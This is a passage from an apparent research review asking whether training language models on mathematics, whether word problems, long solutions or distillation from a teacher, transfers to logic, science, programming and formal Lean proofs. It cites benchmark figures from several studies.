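In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used eight benchmarks of general reasoning, including logic puzzles, science questions and common sense, to compare several kinds of mathematical training. For most comparisons, they gave each model and its baseline the same training in ordinary conversation so that both could interpret the questions.

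Training on short worked solutions to word problems and competition problems helped the least. It raised Mistral-7B's GSM8K score from 40.7 to 72.4 percent but lowered its scores on six of the eight general benchmarks. Its score on a benchmark of judging mathematical solutions written by others barely changed, going from 21.5 to 21.2 percent. That result is especially relevant to proofs, because a model that learns to produce right answers hasn't necessarily learned to recognise a valid argument.

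Continued pretraining on mathematical text gave somewhat better results. DeepSeekMath, which was trained this way, beat the model it was built on in six of the eight benchmarks. A similar model built on Mistral-7B improved on only four. Zhou and colleagues found that questions in a large collection of mathematical web text overlapped more with the general benchmarks than questions in a typical set of word problems did, which may explain part of the benefit.

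Training on long solutions had the clearest effect. LIMO is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct further trained on just 817 mathematics problems with long, self-checking solutions. Its score rose from 65.4 to 73.1 percent on logical reading questions and from 26.4 to 44.5 percent on logic puzzles, but fell from 95.9 to 94.5 percent on the word problems in GSM8K. Someone tracking only GSM8K would therefore have missed the large gains in logic.

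Another model, s1.1, allows a more direct comparison. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to shorten the mostly mathematical solutions in its training data, then trained a second version of the model on the shortened solutions.

| Benchmark | Before | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| Logical reading questions (LogiQA) | 65.4% | 59.6% | 73.9% |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 26.4% | 21.1% | 37.0% |
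| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.0% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
| Predicting what code does (CRUX) | 69.3% | 52.1% | 65.9% |

Given the same training questions, models trained on long solutions did better on every benchmark and wrote much longer responses. On the logical reading questions, LIMO's average response grew from 414 to 2,303 tokens. From a thousand or so examples, these models learned to spend more time using what they knew, but they probably didn't learn much logic or science.

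Longer responses can't fully explain the improvement, though. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised another Qwen2.5 model's score on the same logical reading questions from 54.8 to 63.9 percent, and its responses hardly got longer.

### Shared methods and shared topics

For practice at one kind of mathematics to help with another, the two kinds might need to share a subject, such as probability, or a method of solving problems. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the effects of subject and method.

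They used two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), and two approaches. One approach is to find an invariant, a quantity that never changes. For example, if someone repeatedly replaces two numbers on a board with their sum, the total stays the same, so the last number left must equal the original total. The other is double counting, which means counting the same things in two ways. If everyone at a party reports how many hands they shook, the reports add up to twice the number of handshakes, because each handshake involves two people.

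Together, these make four groups, or cells, of 500 problems. The researchers test a model on one cell, the target, after training it on another, the source. The table shows the arrangement when the target is probability problems that use invariants:

| | Probability | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants | Target | Source with the same approach |
| Double counting | Source with the same topic | Not used for this target |

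One copy of the model trains on 450 problems with the same approach, and another trains on 450 with the same topic. Both then attempt all 500 target problems, and the outcome measure is the difference between their scores.

Each cell takes a turn as the target, so each also serves once as the same-approach source and once as the same-topic source. If one cell's unusually clear solutions added 5 points to any target, they would raise one comparison by 5 points and lower another by 5, and the changes would cancel in the average.

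Goudarzi and colleagues ran this test on five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, repeating each training run three times. Training on the same approach beat training on the same topic in all 20 comparisons (five models times four targets), by an average of 10.8 points. On combinatorics problems that use invariants, Llama-3-8B scored 0.8 percent before training, 6.4 percent after same-topic training and 25.7 percent after same-approach training. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the five before training, got worse on every target after same-topic training.

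In a smaller test with one run per model, additional examples helped only if they shared the approach. As the number of examples rose from 150 to 450, the gain from same-approach training grew from 9.7 to 13.3 points, while the gain from same-topic training stayed at about 2 points.

A second experiment crossed number theory and geometry with two other approaches, complement reasoning and the pigeonhole principle. Complement reasoning counts the unwanted cases and subtracts them from the total. The pigeonhole principle says that if there are more objects than boxes, some box must hold at least two objects. Again the same approach did better in all 20 comparisons, this time by an average of 14.3 points.

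Familiar wording doesn't explain these results, because the problems on the same topic were worded more like the target than the problems with the same approach were. Learning the answer format doesn't explain them either, since both kinds of training taught it. But the comparison of wording covered only the problem statements, and a single AI model generated all the problems, so problems that share an approach may also share a simple recipe for the answer. In the second experiment, the advantage averaged about 25 points on pigeonhole problems and only 4 on complement problems, as one might expect if the pigeonhole solutions were especially easy to imitate.

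The result is a reason not to treat "mathematics" as one kind of task when forecasting. A typical GSM8K solution is a chain of calculations, while a proof may use induction, contradiction or case analysis. Training on logic puzzles that involve case analysis could conceivably help more with some proofs than training on word problems.

### Training that did not transfer

Hassid and colleagues found almost no transfer between mathematics and programming. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on either 3.2 million mathematics questions or 2.6 million programming questions, all with worked solutions. The 14-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 92.5 percent on MATH-500 but zero on LiveCodeBench. The programming model of the same size scored 60.3 percent on LiveCodeBench but 0.1 percent on MATH-500.

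Those scores probably exaggerate the loss. The base model could already solve more than half of the MATH-500 problems under the relaxed grading. A model trained only to write programs may answer a mathematics question with a program, or at least leave out the box the grader looks for. Hassid and colleagues reported relaxed grading only for the base models, so it isn't clear how much mathematical ability the programming model still had.

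The amount of training may explain why Ren and colleagues got such different results. Each of Hassid and colleagues' models processed about 100 billion tokens, with a peak learning rate six times Ren and colleagues' default. Ren and colleagues found that their gains in other subjects also shrank or disappeared when they trained for longer with a high, constant learning rate.

Hassid and colleagues also trained models from random starting values, with no pretraining. With 14 billion parameters, such a model scored 79.2 percent on MATH-500 after the mathematics training and 51.0 percent on LiveCodeBench after the programming training. This fits the contingent world, in which developers build each ability separately. A model can score high in mathematics without any general knowledge of language, and that score is no evidence of its ability at other tasks. Leading developers instead train models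 on a mix of many subjects, which Hassid and colleagues did not test.

### Skills that come from the teacher

Some apparent transfer between subjects comes from the model that supplies the training signal, and the topic of the questions matters little. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own response and a teacher model evaluates each token. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3, the signal is ln(0.6/0.3), or +0.69, when the teacher gives it 0.6, and ln(0.1/0.3), or −1.10, when the teacher gives it 0.1.

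When the teacher was good at mathematics, students trained only on programming or science questions improved at mathematics nearly to the teacher's level. The difficulty of the questions also made little difference. Problems the teacher never solved worked as well as those it always solved, and GSM8K questions alone produced more than 80 percent of the usual gain on a set of mostly competition-level benchmarks. Li and colleagues conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning, regardless of what the questions are about.

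This worked well mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model. A teacher from a different base model improved the student mostly on the kind of question it was trained on. In one experiment, a student learned mathematics from an unrelated teacher, and science and instruction-following from a related teacher that was also excellent at mathematics. Increasing the share of mathematics questions lowered the student's scores on all four mathematics benchmarks, because it reduced the related teacher's influence.

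Weaknesses carried over too. One teacher was worse at science than its student, and the student's science score fell even when it trained on science questions.

A developer who distils a strong prover into a new model using word problems might therefore see proof scores rise. Questions about chemistry might have worked nearly as well, so the gain shouldn't be credited to the word problems. The same caution applies to fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. In Ren and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen3-32B generated the solutions, and some of the gains in programming and science may come more from learning its way of solving problems than from any connection between those subjects and mathematics.

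### From informal to formal mathematics

Experiments on formal proof date back to GPT-f, which Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever built at OpenAI in 2020 to write proofs for Metamath, an older proof checker. Pretraining on ordinary web text helped GPT-f prove more theorems, and pretraining on mathematical text helped it more. This was transfer from informal to formal mathematics, although the mathematical text also included computer code, which may have contributed to the gain. The transfer came from broad pretraining, much like the benefits that Zhou and colleagues later found for DeepSeekMath, not from practice on word problems.

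The cleanest way to test whether training on informal reasoning improves theorem proving in Lean would be to train only one of two copies of a model on informal reasoning, then train both on the same Lean proofs and compare them. Comparing existing provers is a poor substitute because they usually differ in their base models, Lean data and further training.

Training on formal proofs may make models worse at informal math. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, one Goedel prover got few final-answer questions right, and hints in ordinary language made two of these provers worse at Lean. Heavy training on a single kind of output could produce both results, as it did for Hassid and colleagues' programming models. But without scores for the provers' base models, we can't tell how much informal skill the provers had before this training.

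### What successful transfer requires

In most of the successful cases, the model already had much of the knowledge needed for the second task. Eight hundred mathematics problems can teach a model already trained on a lot of science to check its conclusions, though they can't teach it graduate science. Ren and colleagues' stronger models benefited more than their weaker ones, and Hassid and colleagues' models without pretraining scored zero outside the subject they had trained on.

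The training also has to provide something the second task can use, such as a solution method or a habit of checking. Training on short solutions to word problems often improved answers to similar questions without encouraging the search and revision that harder problems need. Finally, the training must leave the model's other abilities intact. Learning from its own attempts, or from a closely related teacher model, seems to make this easier, while very long training on one format makes it harder.

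Word-problem training could therefore have different effects on Lean proofs in different models. A model that can recall much of Mathlib but stops too early might prove many more theorems after learning to check and revise its work, even if it learned this from arithmetic, but a model trained on little Lean code would still be unable to recall the names of the lemmas. If newer models were trained on more Lean code than older ones, the same word-problem training could help them more, and a forecast based on the older models' gains would be too low.
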